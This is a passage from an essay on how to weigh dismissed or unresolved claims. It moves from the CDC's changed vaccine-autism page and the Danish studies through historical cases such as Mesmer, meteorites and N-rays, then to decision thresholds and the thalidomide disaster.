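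A useful summary would include the size of the effect that is still possible. For the MMR vaccine, the upper end of the Danish interval is 1.02. Even if the true value were that high, only about 2 in every 102 vaccinated children with autism would have it because of the vaccine. The CDC also objects that the studies may have missed vulnerable subgroups. Hviid and colleagues looked separately at several, but no study can rule out an effect in a small enough subgroup. If 1 child in 100 develops autism anyway, and the vaccine caused it in a further 1 in 10,000, the overall rate would rise by 1%. A study as precise as the Danish one would be hardly more likely to detect that increase than to report an effect when there was none.

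The CDC has a better point about the other vaccines that babies receive. Most of the large studies concern MMR, but the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" covers every vaccine. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, judged the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A government review in 2021 found no new studies of that link. For a long time, then, it was fair to say that nobody had looked properly at that vaccine.

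A Danish study from 2025 narrows the gap. It examined the aluminium salts in several infant vaccines and covered more than a million children, according to *Large Danish Study*, published by Statens Serum Institut, which carried out the research. The researchers found no increase in any of 50 conditions, including autism. CIDRAP's *No link between aluminum-adjuvanted childhood vaccines, conditions such as autism* reports a hazard ratio of 0.93 for developmental disorders as a group for each extra milligram of aluminium. The study provides direct evidence about aluminium but only indirect evidence about the vaccines' other ingredients.

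The CDC replies that the study's supplementary material includes a 67% increase in Asperger's syndrome per milligram among children born from 2007 on. But the study covers 50 conditions, each split by year of birth and in other ways, and with so many comparisons a few will look alarming by chance. Someone who picks out one of them is like a newspaper that prints only the dreams that came true. It would be reasonable to test that figure in another country's records.

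Doctors and former officials reacted angrily to the new page. Sean O'Leary, who heads the infectious diseases committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics, called it "madness". Susan Kressly, the Academy's president, told Good Morning America that the conclusion was "clear and unambiguous" and that there was no link. Daniel Jernigan, who had resigned from the CDC that August, accused Kennedy of replacing evidence-based decisions with "decision-based evidence making", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. They are right about the weight of the evidence on MMR. But a worried parent who reads on one site that there is no link, and on another that nobody has ruled one out, needs the 2% figure to see how both could be true.

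The page has since changed. Its first version kept the old heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk and a note that the heading remained only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, the doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee. In July 2026 the CDC replaced the note with a statement that "scientists have not identified the root causes of autism", and Cassidy then agreed to support the president's nominee to run the agency. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reported that the page still relied on a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine, although the publisher had retracted it in May. In early September 2026 the page still had the heading, the asterisk and the sentence about what studies "have not ruled out".

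Kennedy has also started his own search for the causes of autism. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, reported in August that after more than a year it had produced no evidence against vaccines, although President Trump had just ordered cuts to the recommended childhood vaccinations and publicly blamed them for autism. The lack of findings so far should barely change anyone's odds, because outsiders don't know what data Kennedy's researchers have or how they are analysing them, and so can't estimate the detection probability. The psychologist Helen Tager-Flusberg, who runs the Coalition of Autism Scientists, called the search "about the most closed project that I've ever heard of".

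## What the history of electricity and other once-strange claims shows

People who believe in something that researchers have failed to find often reply that science has been wrong before, and electricity is their favourite example. If a traveller in 1650 had said that he saw a man kill a turkey with a jar of water, his listeners would have thought him a liar or a dupe. A century later, Benjamin Franklin was killing turkeys in Philadelphia with electricity stored in such jars. Believers argue that if electricity once sounded like magic, a healer who feels energy in her hands today may be describing something that scientists will understand in a hundred years.

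The argument is partly right. How strange a report sounds depends on what the listener already knows, as it did for Hume's Indian prince, and strangeness alone never justifies giving a claim a probability of zero. But the argument is meant to make the healer's report believable, which would require dismissed reports to turn out to be true fairly often, and people who use it rarely say how often that happens.

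Retellings of these episodes tend to embellish the history. The Geophysical Institute's *Early UFO Skeptics* compares scientists' doubts about flying saucers with their earlier refusal to believe in meteorites. In that article, the French Academy of Sciences sent a commission to investigate a fall in 1768, and the commission rejected the testimony of numerous eyewitnesses. Marvin's (2007) *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research* gives a more modest account, in which a priest sent the Academy a piece of the stone and three members analysed it. The Geophysical Institute's article also quotes a sneer about lying Yankee professors that many writers attribute to Thomas Jefferson on poor evidence. *Fact and Theory and Extraordinary Claims*, in the religious publication Meridian Magazine, also uses the Academy's mistake in an argument about what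 to believe.

### Sparks that anyone could make

In 1729 Stephen Gray, a retired dyer in London, found that a rubbed glass tube could pass its power to attract feathers along hundreds of feet of thread. The next year he hung a boy from silk cords, held the rubbed tube near the boy's feet, and watched scraps of brass leaf fly up to his face. In Paris, Charles Du Fay repeated the experiments, took the boy's place, and gave off sparks when an assistant touched him. He also found two kinds of electricity, and that objects with the same kind repelled each other while objects with different kinds attracted.

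Gray's results were very odd, but nobody had to take his word for them, because anyone with a glass tube and some thread could repeat his experiments. The Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, gave him its Copley Medal in 1731 and again in 1732.

The Leyden jar, which dates from 1745, made the effects much stronger. It stored electricity in a glass jar of water with a wire running into it, and gave a violent shock to anyone who held the jar and touched the wire. Course Bible's *Benjamin Franklin Experiments With Electricity* repeats the story that at least three people invented it independently. The French physicist Jean-Antoine Nollet discharged one through 180 of the king's guards, who were holding hands and all jumped at once.

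Franklin, a printer, saw some electrical experiments in Boston in 1746. Soon afterwards Peter Collinson, a member of the Royal Society, sent a glass tube to the library that Franklin had helped to found. Franklin's letters, reprinted in *Benjamin Franklin Experiments With Electricity* (2013), describe the machine that he and his friends used instead of rubbing tubes by hand. They turned a glass sphere with a handle like a grindstone's, and a few turns charged a jar. The machine fitted in a box, so they could take it anywhere.

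Electrical experiments hardly worked in the West Indies, and Franklin blamed the moisture in the air. Anyone could check that explanation by trying the same machine on a dry day and a damp one.

### Franklin and the lightning

Franklin came to think that lightning was a huge electric spark. In July 1750 he wrote to Collinson and proposed putting a pointed iron rod on a high building to see whether it drew electricity from a thundercloud.

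Franklin's *Autobiography* describes the cool reception his work on electricity got. Collinson had Franklin's letters read at the Royal Society, whose members did not at first think them worth printing. Franklin also sent a Dr Mitchel a paper arguing that lightning is electricity, and Mitchel replied that the experts had laughed at it.

Franklin wrote this nearly forty years later, when he was famous, and the Society's archives suggest a shorter period of neglect. According to its catalogue, the members heard his letter *Of the effects of lightning* on 14 November 1751, six months before anyone had tested his idea, and then published it in their *Philosophical Transactions*.

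*Benjamin Franklin and His Electrical Kite* (1906) dates the test to 10 May 1752 at Marly, near Paris, where the naturalist Thomas-François Dalibard had put up a rod. Dalibard was away when the storm came, so an old soldier he had left in charge drew the sparks, then fetched the village priest, who drew more. Another experimenter repeated the test in Paris eight days later. Guillaume Mazeas described the French experiments in a letter dated 20 May, which the Royal Society heard on 4 June. Franklin's own account of drawing electricity from a cloud with a kite did not reach the Society until December. APS News' *May 10, 1752* (2000) points out that he was not the first to do it, although schoolchildren learn that he was.

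The Royal Society gave Franklin the Copley Medal in November 1753, just over three years after he had proposed the test. Nollet, who had a rival theory, remained unconvinced. Franklin says that Nollet at first could not believe such work came from America, and that he lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

Electricity is therefore a poor example of a strange report that scientists wrongly dismissed. They accepted its strangest effects almost as soon as they saw them. Some laughed at Franklin's theory about lightning for about two years. Dalibard could test it without Franklin, who was 4,000 miles away, and a soldier with no stake in the matter got the result.

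### The invisible fluid that failed its tests

Franz Anton Mesmer, a doctor from Vienna, arrived in Paris in 1778 and claimed to have discovered another invisible fluid, which he called animal magnetism. He said that it filled the universe, that all illness came from a disturbance of its flow through the body, and that he could correct the flow with his hands or an iron rod. His patients sat around a large oak tub with iron rods sticking out of the lid, and many coughed, cried out or fell into convulsions, which he called crises. Donaldson (2014) translates the main documents in *The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*, including instructions in which Mesmer tells his pupils that one can magnetise a bottle much as one charges a Leyden jar.

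The comparison was natural, because forty years earlier a jar that stored an invisible fluid and made people convulse would have sounded just as unlikely. Thousands of Parisians took an interest, and many said he had cured them.

The Paris medical faculty treated Mesmer's claim badly. In 1780 he proposed a trial in which 24 patients would draw lots, twelve going to him and twelve to ordinary doctors. One member called him a charlatan and wanted the faculty to reject all such claims without examining them. The faculty turned the trial down and threatened to expel Mesmer's supporter Charles Deslon. It was right that the fluid didn't exist, but it had no evidence. The trial might not have supplied any, because ordinary doctors then bled and purged their patients, and Mesmer's twelve could have done better just by avoiding this.

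In 1784 Louis XVI appointed a commission whose members included Franklin, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and the astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly. Mesmer refused to let anyone examine his methods, so the commissioners studied Deslon's. Deslon wanted them to count cures. They refused because people often recover without treatment, so counting cures would make the fluid look real even if it did not exist.

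Lavoisier planned to separate any effect of magnetism from the effect of the patient's belief in it. The commissioners would magnetise some people without their knowledge and persuade others that they were being magnetised when they were not.

Deslon said that any sensitive person who stood under a tree he had magnetised would feel the effect. For the test, he chose a sensitive boy of about twelve and magnetised an apricot tree in Franklin's garden at Passy. The commissioners blindfolded the boy and led him to four other trees. At the first, 27 feet from the magnetised tree, he sweated and coughed. He grew dizzier at the next two. At the fourth, 48 feet away, he lost consciousness and his limbs went stiff. Deslon explained that all trees are naturally magnetic. The commissioners replied that, if so, a sensitive person could never safely walk in a garden.

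Two of Deslon's women patients had similar crises. One, blindfolded, believed that he was in the room, and the other believed that he was magnetising her through a closed door. The second bit her hand hard enough to leave marks. The first later had a crisis at the fourth of several ordinary porcelain cups, then drank calmly from the cup Deslon had magnetised and said she felt better.

These trials showed that people could have crises without any magnetism, but not that magnetism did nothing, because different causes can have the same effect. The commissioners designed another trial to meet this objection. They replaced the door between two rooms with a sheet of paper and invited the linen worker who had bitten her hand to discuss some sewing. She sat with her back to the paper while a doctor magnetised her through it for half an hour from a foot and a half away. She chatted cheerfully and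 felt nothing. He then went into her room and, with her agreement, magnetised her openly from the same distance, but with the poles arranged so that, in Deslon's theory, they should have had no effect. She felt ill within three minutes and had had a full crisis within twelve.

The commissioners concluded that touch, imitation and above all imagination produced the effects, and that the fluid did not exist. They had tested only a few people, but Deslon had picked those he considered most sensitive, so the tests had a high chance of detecting any real effect. Their reasoning was weaker when they discounted the sensations of poor patients partly because educated ones felt nothing. Poverty did not make the patients unreliable, but the commissioners also noted that they were paying these patients, which was a better reason for caution.

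Deslon mostly accepted the result. In June he told the commissioners that imagination played the largest part, and he suggested that doctors use it. Bailly told the Academy of Sciences that the trials offered facts for a new science, "that of the influence of the mental on the physical". Donaldson points out that Mesmer did not practise hypnosis, though other people probably discovered it while experimenting with animal magnetism. In the 1840s the Scottish surgeon James Braid rejected the fluid but found that he could produce trances by having people stare at a bright object. He popularised the word "hypnotism". Doctors still sometimes use hypnosis to relieve pain.

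Mesmer's patients really did have crises, and many probably did feel better, so their reports of their own experience were largely true. A believer might count this as vindication, but people had laughed at or embraced Mesmer's explanation, which was false.

### Stones from a clear sky

Meteorites are a much better example of experts wrongly rejecting ordinary people's reports. On 13 September 1768, harvesters at Lucé in France heard thunderclaps and a loud hiss, then saw a stone fall into a field. They found it half buried and too hot to hold. Three members of the Academy of Sciences analysed the stone, including Lavoisier, who was then at the start of his career.

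The chemists found a thin black crust around grey material with shiny specks. By weight, the stone was about 55% earthy matter, 36% iron and 8.5% sulphur. They concluded that it was a lump of sandstone rich in pyrite, an iron mineral, which lightning had struck on the ground. A second stone, from Normandy, was very similar. The chemists inferred that lightning is more likely to strike rocks containing pyrite, though the obvious inference was that the two stones had a common origin.

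In 1784 Lavoisier insisted that nobody should accept a new cause when a known one explains the facts. The same rule had given the wrong answer in 1769 because the known cause, lightning, did not explain the facts. The harvesters had seen no lightning and the sky was clear.

Lightning seemed a good explanation for reports of falling stones partly because of Franklin's work on electricity. In 1767 an Italian physicist wrote to him supporting the idea that lightning had thrown a stone into the air at Albareto. In 1790 Andreas Stütz, of the imperial natural history collection in Vienna, published the sworn statements of seven witnesses from widely separated places who had seen or heard a mass of iron fall in Croatia in 1751. He thought that something real lay behind the statements, but that in his own day "it would be unpardonable to regard such fairy tales as likely", and he suggested that lightning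 had turned iron ore into metal. The science of electricity, which is supposed to show how magic becomes respectable, was used here to explain away true reports.

The experts had other reasons for doubt. Aristotle and Newton had both held that there were no small bodies in space beyond the Moon, so there seemed to be nowhere for a stone to fall from. Country people had also long treasured "lightning-stones" that they believed had fallen in storms. According to the sociologist Ron Westrum's *Lightning-Stones* (1978), scholars had shown that most of these were fossils or prehistoric axes. Only one kind, a heavy mineral with a black crust, included real meteorites. Because most such reports had proved mistaken, nobody wanted to look foolish by accepting the rest.

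In July 1790 a fireball exploded over south-west France and stones fell around Barbotan. A mayor and his deputy signed a statement that at least 300 citizens had seen it. The editor of a science journal thought it sad that a town would certify folk tales, and called the event "physically impossible". The editors of another journal had a better argument. They wrote that people who see a fireball run out to look for stones, that anyone who finds a blackish one will say it has just fallen, and that if the story spreads, people will find thousands. This is a reasonable account of how a false report might arise, and a listener could test it by checking whether the stones matched the local rock.

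Ernst Chladni, a German physicist who had trained in law, spent three weeks in a library in 1793 collecting old reports of fireballs and falling stones. The reports were so alike across countries and centuries that he concluded the witnesses were telling the truth. In his 1794 book, he argued that stones and lumps of iron fall to earth from space and make fireballs on the way. German reviewers were hostile. The historian Matthieu Gounelle, cited in Smithsonian Magazine, considers it a weakness of the book that Chladni had never visited the site of a fall or interviewed witnesses.

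He was lucky that, two months after the book appeared, stones fell near Siena in front of many witnesses, which reopened the question, according to *Siena, 1794*. Three more well-publicised falls had followed by 1798. The English chemist Edward Howard and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon then compared stones from several falls, and in February 1802 they reported that the stones were very like one another and unlike ordinary rock. Howard found nickel in the grains of metal inside them, and also in the large masses of iron that people said had fallen from the sky. Chance and lightning could hardly explain these findings.

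On 26 April 1803, about 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy. The interior minister sent a young physicist, Jean-Baptiste Biot, to investigate. His account appears in *The Meteorite Report*. According to AAS (2018), he sought out witnesses of different kinds, weighed their credibility and possible biases, and showed that the stones differed from the rock of the area. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* credits his report with converting nearly everyone. Marvin gives more of the credit to the chemistry, which had persuaded leading scientists in three countries the year before, and says that L'Aigle won over the last sceptics.

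Experts accepted that stones fall from the sky nearly 35 years after the fall at Lucé and nine years after Chladni's book. In the 1950s, astronomers first showed from their orbits that meteorites come from within the solar system.

In *Control of the Data*, another part of his study, Westrum argues that the evidence in 1772 and 1801 differed only in quantity. He thinks scientists changed their minds because chemical analysis let them tell real meteorites from false ones without relying on witnesses. He seems right about why they changed their minds, but Howard's discovery of nickel was a new kind of evidence.

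Retellings have made the Academy look worse than it was. In a history of geology, Zittel (1901) says the Lucé commission declared a fall physically impossible. Marvin attributes those words to the journal editor at the time of Barbotan. The Academy published a short note saying it was far from concluding that thunder had produced the stones, and invited physicists to send in anything new.

### Rays that only some people could see

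In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy, announced that he had found a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. His evidence was that a faint spark or a glowing screen looked slightly brighter to him in a dark room when the rays struck it. The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell* describes how other French researchers then reported that wood and aluminium let the rays through, that water stopped them, and that both living and dead bodies gave them off.

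Physicists had good reason to take N-rays seriously. Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays only eight years earlier, and they had sounded at least as unlikely. Anyone who trusted strange new rays because X-rays had gone from seeming impossible to being used in hospitals would have believed in N-rays too.

Most researchers outside France saw nothing, and in September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood went to Nancy to investigate. Blondlot used an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum. APS's *September 1904* describes how Wood quietly removed the prism in the dark and asked Blondlot to repeat the measurement. Blondlot still saw the same pattern.

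Blondlot's case also included photographs (MIT Libraries, 2011). In his letter to *Nature*, which Kook Science's *N ray* reproduces, Wood pointed out that the experimenter knew which exposures were supposed to be brighter and might unconsciously hold the plate in place a fraction of a second longer for those. He suggested that Blondlot's side repeat the work together with two German physicists who had failed to find the rays.

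The affair lasted about 18 months. Physicists elsewhere lost interest after Wood's letter, although Blondlot continued to believe in the rays. His sincerity and standing would have impressed any listener, but they were very little evidence of whether the rays existed.

### Hearing a meteor as it passes

For centuries, some people have reported hearing a meteor hiss or crackle at the moment they saw it. This seems impossible, because light from a meteor 80 kilometres up arrives almost at once, while sound takes about four minutes. Lipuma (2017), in *Why can we see and hear meteors at the same time?*, traces the first published account of such sounds to the astronomer Edmond Halley, who in 1714 described a meteor that had crossed Italy in 1676. Lemonick (2017), in *Why meteors snap, crackle and pop*, notes that Halley is said to have dismissed the sounds as imagination.

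Halley had reason to doubt the reports of hissing, since witnesses may expect fire to hiss or misremember when they heard the later boom. But people assumed that the sound had to travel from the meteor. In 1980 the physicist Colin Keay suggested that the meteor gives off radio waves, which travel at the speed of light and make objects near the listener vibrate. The study that Lipuma and Lemonick discuss develops this explanation, with metal structures turning the waves into sound.

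*Photoacoustic sounds from meteors* (2017) offers a different explanation. A fireball's light flickers rapidly. When strong flickering light falls on hair, clothing or leaves, their surfaces warm and cool in time with it, making small pressure waves in the air. The researchers calculated that a meteor somewhat dimmer than the full Moon could produce a sound of about 25 decibels, quieter than a whisper, and they demonstrated the effect in the laboratory. According to Sandia Lab News (2017), they chose to study a Czech fireball of December 2014 because cameras had recorded it well and a few of the many people who saw it had reported popping and sizzling.

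This removes the main reason for doubting those witnesses, because their accounts no longer require sound to travel faster than it can, but it doesn't prove that they heard the meteor. Three centuries after Halley, scientists still disagree about the cause, and Lemonick notes that they have also argued over whether the effect is real. A clear recording from a microphone beside a camera would be stronger evidence than another hundred witnesses.

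### One thousand dismissed claims

These cases were all memorable enough for somebody to write them down, which makes them a bad sample of dismissed claims. Suppose that experts have dismissed 1,000 strange claims and that 10 later proved true. Historians and journalists love a story of vindication, so they tell the story of 9 of the 10. They also remember about 1 in 100 of the failures, usually because the affair was colourful, as with N-rays. (All these figures are invented.)

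| | Later vindicated | Never vindicated | Share vindicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dismissed claims | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Claims people still talk about | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Forgotten claims | 1 | 980 | 0.1% |

Someone who knows only the famous cases would think a dismissed claim has a nearly even chance of being true, when the real chance is 1 in 100. If she collected only stories in which the experts were wrong, she would think the chance was even higher.

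The argument also confuses the share of great discoveries that were once dismissed with the share of dismissed claims that prove to be great discoveries. Suppose that scientists accepted 20 great discoveries in the same period, including the 10 they had at first dismissed. Half of all great discoveries would then have been dismissed at first, but 99% of dismissed claims would still have come to nothing, so dismissal would not be a sign of greatness. It would not be a requirement either, since nobody dismissed the other 10 discoveries.

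Nobody can replace the invented figures with real ones, because most dismissed claims left no record. The person told a few friends or wrote a letter that a professor threw away. The closest thing to a full count is the follow-up of reported drug reactions, which journals printed before anyone knew which reports were right. A historian who tried to count strange claims in general would have to decide what counts as dismissal and what counts as vindication. Some members of the Royal Society laughed at Franklin, but others had one of his letters on lightning printed within months. Country people were right that stones fell, but wrong that they came with the lightning, and Mesmer's patients were right about their crises. Some cases, such as the sounds of meteors, are still unresolved after 300 years.

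Without a count of how many strange claims turned out to be true and how many turned out to be false, past vindications show only that some strange claims are true. That is a good reply to someone who says a claim must be false because it sounds absurd. But it doesn't show that the claim is probable, and it supports every dismissed claim equally, including those that contradict each other.

### What the successful claims had in common

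A listener can judge a new claim better by asking whether it resembles those that succeeded. Suppose people with no stake in the claims had at some point confirmed 8 of the 10 vindicated ones, but only 40 of the 990 failures. Among dismissed claims with such support, 8 in 48 would be true, or about 17%. That is still a minority, but it is far higher than the 1% for dismissed claims overall.

The claims about lightning and meteorites could be tested without relying on the people who first made them. Dalibard's soldier got sparks without Franklin present, and Howard could test the stones without trusting any farmer's account. Deslon, by contrast, told the commissioners that the tree experiment might fail unless he was there to point his stick at the tree, and most of the people who saw N-rays were Blondlot's colleagues or other French researchers.

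The evidence for the successful claims also got stronger as the tests got stricter. Chemists found more reasons to believe that stones fell from the sky the more closely they looked, while the supposed effects of animal magnetism and N-rays disappeared once the people reporting them didn't know what to expect.

Scientists accepted in 1803 that stones fall from the sky, before they knew where the stones came from. Many thought that volcanoes on the Moon had thrown them out or that they had formed in the atmosphere. It is therefore a mistake to reject a well-supported report because nobody can explain it. Likewise, the healer who feels energy in her hands doesn't need a theory, but she does need a result that somebody else could check, such as telling whether there is a hand near hers when a screen blocks her view.

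All this is easier to see in hindsight. In 1780, reports of falling stones had none of these marks except the stones themselves, so a careful listener would reasonably have given them a low probability, even though stones do fall from the sky.

### Barber and the scientists who would not listen

Scientists sometimes resist new claims more than the evidence warrants. In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" in *Science*. He complained in the subtitle that scholars had studied religious and ideological opposition to science but not opposition from scientists themselves. In a letter, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004) traced his own interest in the subject back at least to Barber's paper, which by then had 173 citations.

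Barber listed several sources of resistance among scientists, who cling to established theories and favoured methods, defer to people of high standing, neglect outsiders, and side with their own school. In one of his examples, the physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted a paper to the British Association with his name missing. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

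Several of Barber's causes were at work in the 18th century. Scientists doubted reports of meteorites partly because they believed space was empty and partly because the farmers who saw them had low social standing. The Paris medical faculty had its members' livelihoods to protect when it refused to examine Mesmer. The faculty happened to be right about him, which illustrates the limit of Barber's evidence. Barber set out to explain why scientists resist discoveries, so he began with ideas that had turned out to be true. The same resistance also keeps out many false ideas, and his examples cannot show how the two compare.

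In *Savants and Social Intelligence*, Westrum argues that scientists in the meteorite affair were resisting information about odd events that came from outside their community. He thinks "resistance to discovery" is the wrong description. *Meteorites and Other Anomalies* adds that such reports have to cross from the public to the scientific community, where they commonly meet mistrust and ridicule.

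Ridicule can reduce the number of reports. Westrum's *The Effect of Ridicule* describes an Italian scholar, Tata, who could hardly keep from laughing when a young prince told him about a stone that had fallen near the River Crati. Tata asked for the stone and for statements from the witnesses, and both impressed him. But he published his account only in 1794, 39 years later, after the fall near Siena. Anyone who argued during those years that educated men never reported such things was relying on an absence of reports that ridicule had helped to cause.

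## How to act while a claim is unresolved

Scientists took nearly 35 years to accept that the harvesters at Lucé had seen a stone fall. The delay did almost no harm, because accepting the report sooner would have changed hardly anyone's life. Delay matters more when a patient reports that a drug has injured her. Her doctor can withhold belief about the cause, but he still has to decide whether to keep her on the drug, because doing nothing leaves her on it.

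### The threshold for acting

Neyman bought flight insurance although he was convinced that his aeroplane would not crash. The insurance was cheap and the possible loss was large, and a doctor can weigh a doubtful report in the same way. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, C the cost of acting needlessly if it is false, and B the net benefit of acting if it is true, after subtracting whatever the action costs. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is better than doing nothing when:

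p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + B)

If the benefit is 99 times the cost, a person should act on a probability above 1%. If the two are equal, she should wait until the claim is more likely true than false. The American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where H, the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease, replaces C.

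Doctors already reason roughly like this. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very likely. The same doctor would want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on a lung.

Suppose that two women each develop a severe rash while taking a tablet, and that each woman's doctor thinks there is a 2% chance that the tablet caused it. If it did, carrying on would give her a 10% chance of dying. The first woman takes her tablet for hay fever and can switch to another, which carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of its own. The second takes hers for a failing heart. It has no substitute, and without it she would have a 5% chance of dying. (All these figures are invented.)

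| | Hay fever tablet | Heart tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping needlessly (C) | 0.01% | 5% |
| Net benefit of stopping if the tablet is to blame (B) | 9.99% | 5% |
| Threshold for stopping | 0.1% | 50% |
| Her risk of dying if she carries on | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Her risk of dying if she stops | 0.01% | 5% |

The first woman should stop taking the tablet and the second should continue, although the evidence is the same and neither doctor believes the tablet caused the rash. The second doctor should also look for a substitute. If he found one with a risk of 0.1%, the threshold would fall to 1% and the second woman should switch too, even though no one had learned more about the rash. Likewise, Clifford's shipowner could have paid for an inspection without believing his ship was unsound.

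People who agree on every probability can still have different thresholds for acting, because they weigh the outcomes differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider patients who have had a blood clot and must decide whether to keep taking a drug that prevents clots but can cause bleeding. Suppose the drug prevents 80% of new clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. Someone who thinks a bleed and a clot equally bad should take it if her risk of another clot is above 2.5% (2% divided by 0.8). Someone who thinks a bleed twice as bad should take it only if her risk is above 5%. If both have a 4% risk, the first should take the drug and the second should not.

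### Rudner and the belt buckles

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so any scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. He thought that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered how sure they needed to be.

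The usual reply is that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether to act on it. The case of the two women with rashes supports this. A scientist who said he had "accepted" or "rejected" the link between tablet and rash would mislead one of their doctors, but both doctors can use the 2% figure.

Rudner anticipated the reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and so has again decided that the evidence is strong enough. This is not very convincing, since a person can think rain 60% likely without first settling whether 60% is the correct figure. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to communicate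 their results. An adviser often has to put a probability into a few words, such as "possible" or "no clear evidence", and must consider which misunderstanding would do more damage.

### Thalidomide in 1961

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 and advertised it as completely harmless. Doctors in several countries also prescribed it for morning sickness. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, nobody had given it to pregnant animals before it went on sale. The developer of another sedative had done such a test by breeding rats on his drug and examining their young. The lack of evidence that thalidomide harmed unborn babies was therefore very weak evidence that it was safe for them.

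On 4 May 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered a baby with a blocked bowel and phocomelia, in which the long bones of the limbs are short or missing. He delivered another child with similar limbs 20 days later and a third on 8 June. Thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had taken.

In seven years as an obstetrician, McBride had not seen a case of phocomelia at the hospital, which had about 4,000 births a year. If phocomelia ordinarily affects one baby in 10,000, the chance of two more cases within five weeks of the first would be about 1 in 1,400. Across a few thousand hospitals of that size, chance alone would produce such a cluster about once a year, so McBride had good reason to be suspicious but not certain.

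McBride did not need to be certain that thalidomide caused abnormalities before acting. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using the drug, which was easy to do without. He later estimated that almost 20% of babies exposed to it had severe abnormalities, compared with 1.5% of babies in general. If someone counts such an abnormality as 1,000 times as bad as doing without the drug, then on these figures it is worth stopping the drug once the probability that it causes them exceeds about 0.5%.

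McBride twice asked the professor of pharmacology at the University of Sydney to test thalidomide on animals, but the professor did not think circumstantial evidence justified the expense. McBride also told the local representatives of Distillers, which sold the drug in Australia and Britain, about his suspicion. In a lecture reprinted in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, Lenz, a German paediatrician, said there were only conflicting and undocumented reports of how the representatives and McBride's colleagues reacted between June and December.

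McBride's *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, a five-sentence letter that *The Lancet* printed on 16 December, gave the two percentages but not the number of women they covered. He described the damage to the bones and gut and, to check the anecdote, asked whether any readers had seen similar abnormalities in babies whose mothers had taken the drug. By the time the letter was printed, Distillers had withdrawn the drug, partly because of news from Germany.

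A German doctor named Weicker had considered thalidomide as the cause that August, after 5 of 20 mothers of affected babies mentioned it. He dropped the idea because someone wrongly told him that Americans used the drug widely without such births. Lenz first suspected it on 11 November and warned Grünenthal on the 16th. The company withdrew the drug after ten more days of discussion, largely because of press reports. When Weicker rechecked his records, he found 34 mothers who had taken it.

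In reply to McBride's letter, Lenz (1962) reported in *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* 52 malformed infants whose mothers had taken the drug in early pregnancy. He also listed the other names under which companies sold it, which let doctors abroad recognise it. Lenz and Knapp (1962) found in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* that 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg had these malformations, while other malformations had not become more common. Better record-keeping overall could not easily explain that pattern.

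In April 1962, the American specialist Josef Warkany still doubted that thalidomide caused birth defects. Some women had taken it and had healthy babies, and some mothers of affected babies said they had never taken it. But the drug did its damage only during a short period of early pregnancy, and some medicines contained it without naming it. Warkany later said that the real proof came when the epidemic ended after companies withdrew the drug, so withdrawing it had also tested the claim.

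Companies in Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan kept selling thalidomide for several months after the German and British withdrawals. Australian sales stopped on 29 November 1961, according to Albanese's *National apology to all Australians impacted by the thalidomide tragedy* (2023). But The Irish Times' *Thalidomide* (2023) reported that the prime minister admitted in the same speech that Australia had not banned imports or sales, or fully recalled stock from shops and surgeries. A public warning to throw the tablets away would have cost almost nothing. Nunn's *Thalidomide scandal* quotes a survivor, Lisa McManus, who estimates that the mothers of 20 to 30 of the 124 known Australian survivors became pregnant after Distillers had warned the government. Her estimate leaves out affected children who died.

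In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA had delayed approval of thalidomide, partly because of reports that it damaged nerves. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* notes that she asked for data showing it was safe in pregnancy, while the company sent doctors huge numbers of pills for supposed trials. She could refuse the drug without believing that it harmed babies. Regulators elsewhere later set up systems for collecting doctors' suspicions, including the British "Yellow Card" scheme that the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* describes.

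### Reports that matter to investors

Fifty years later, the US Supreme Court considered whether reports of harm can matter to investors. Matrixx Initiatives, which made the cold remedy Zicam, had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. Shareholders sued because the company had not disclosed the reports. The company argued that the reports could not have been important enough to disclose because the shareholders had not alleged a statistically significant number of cases.

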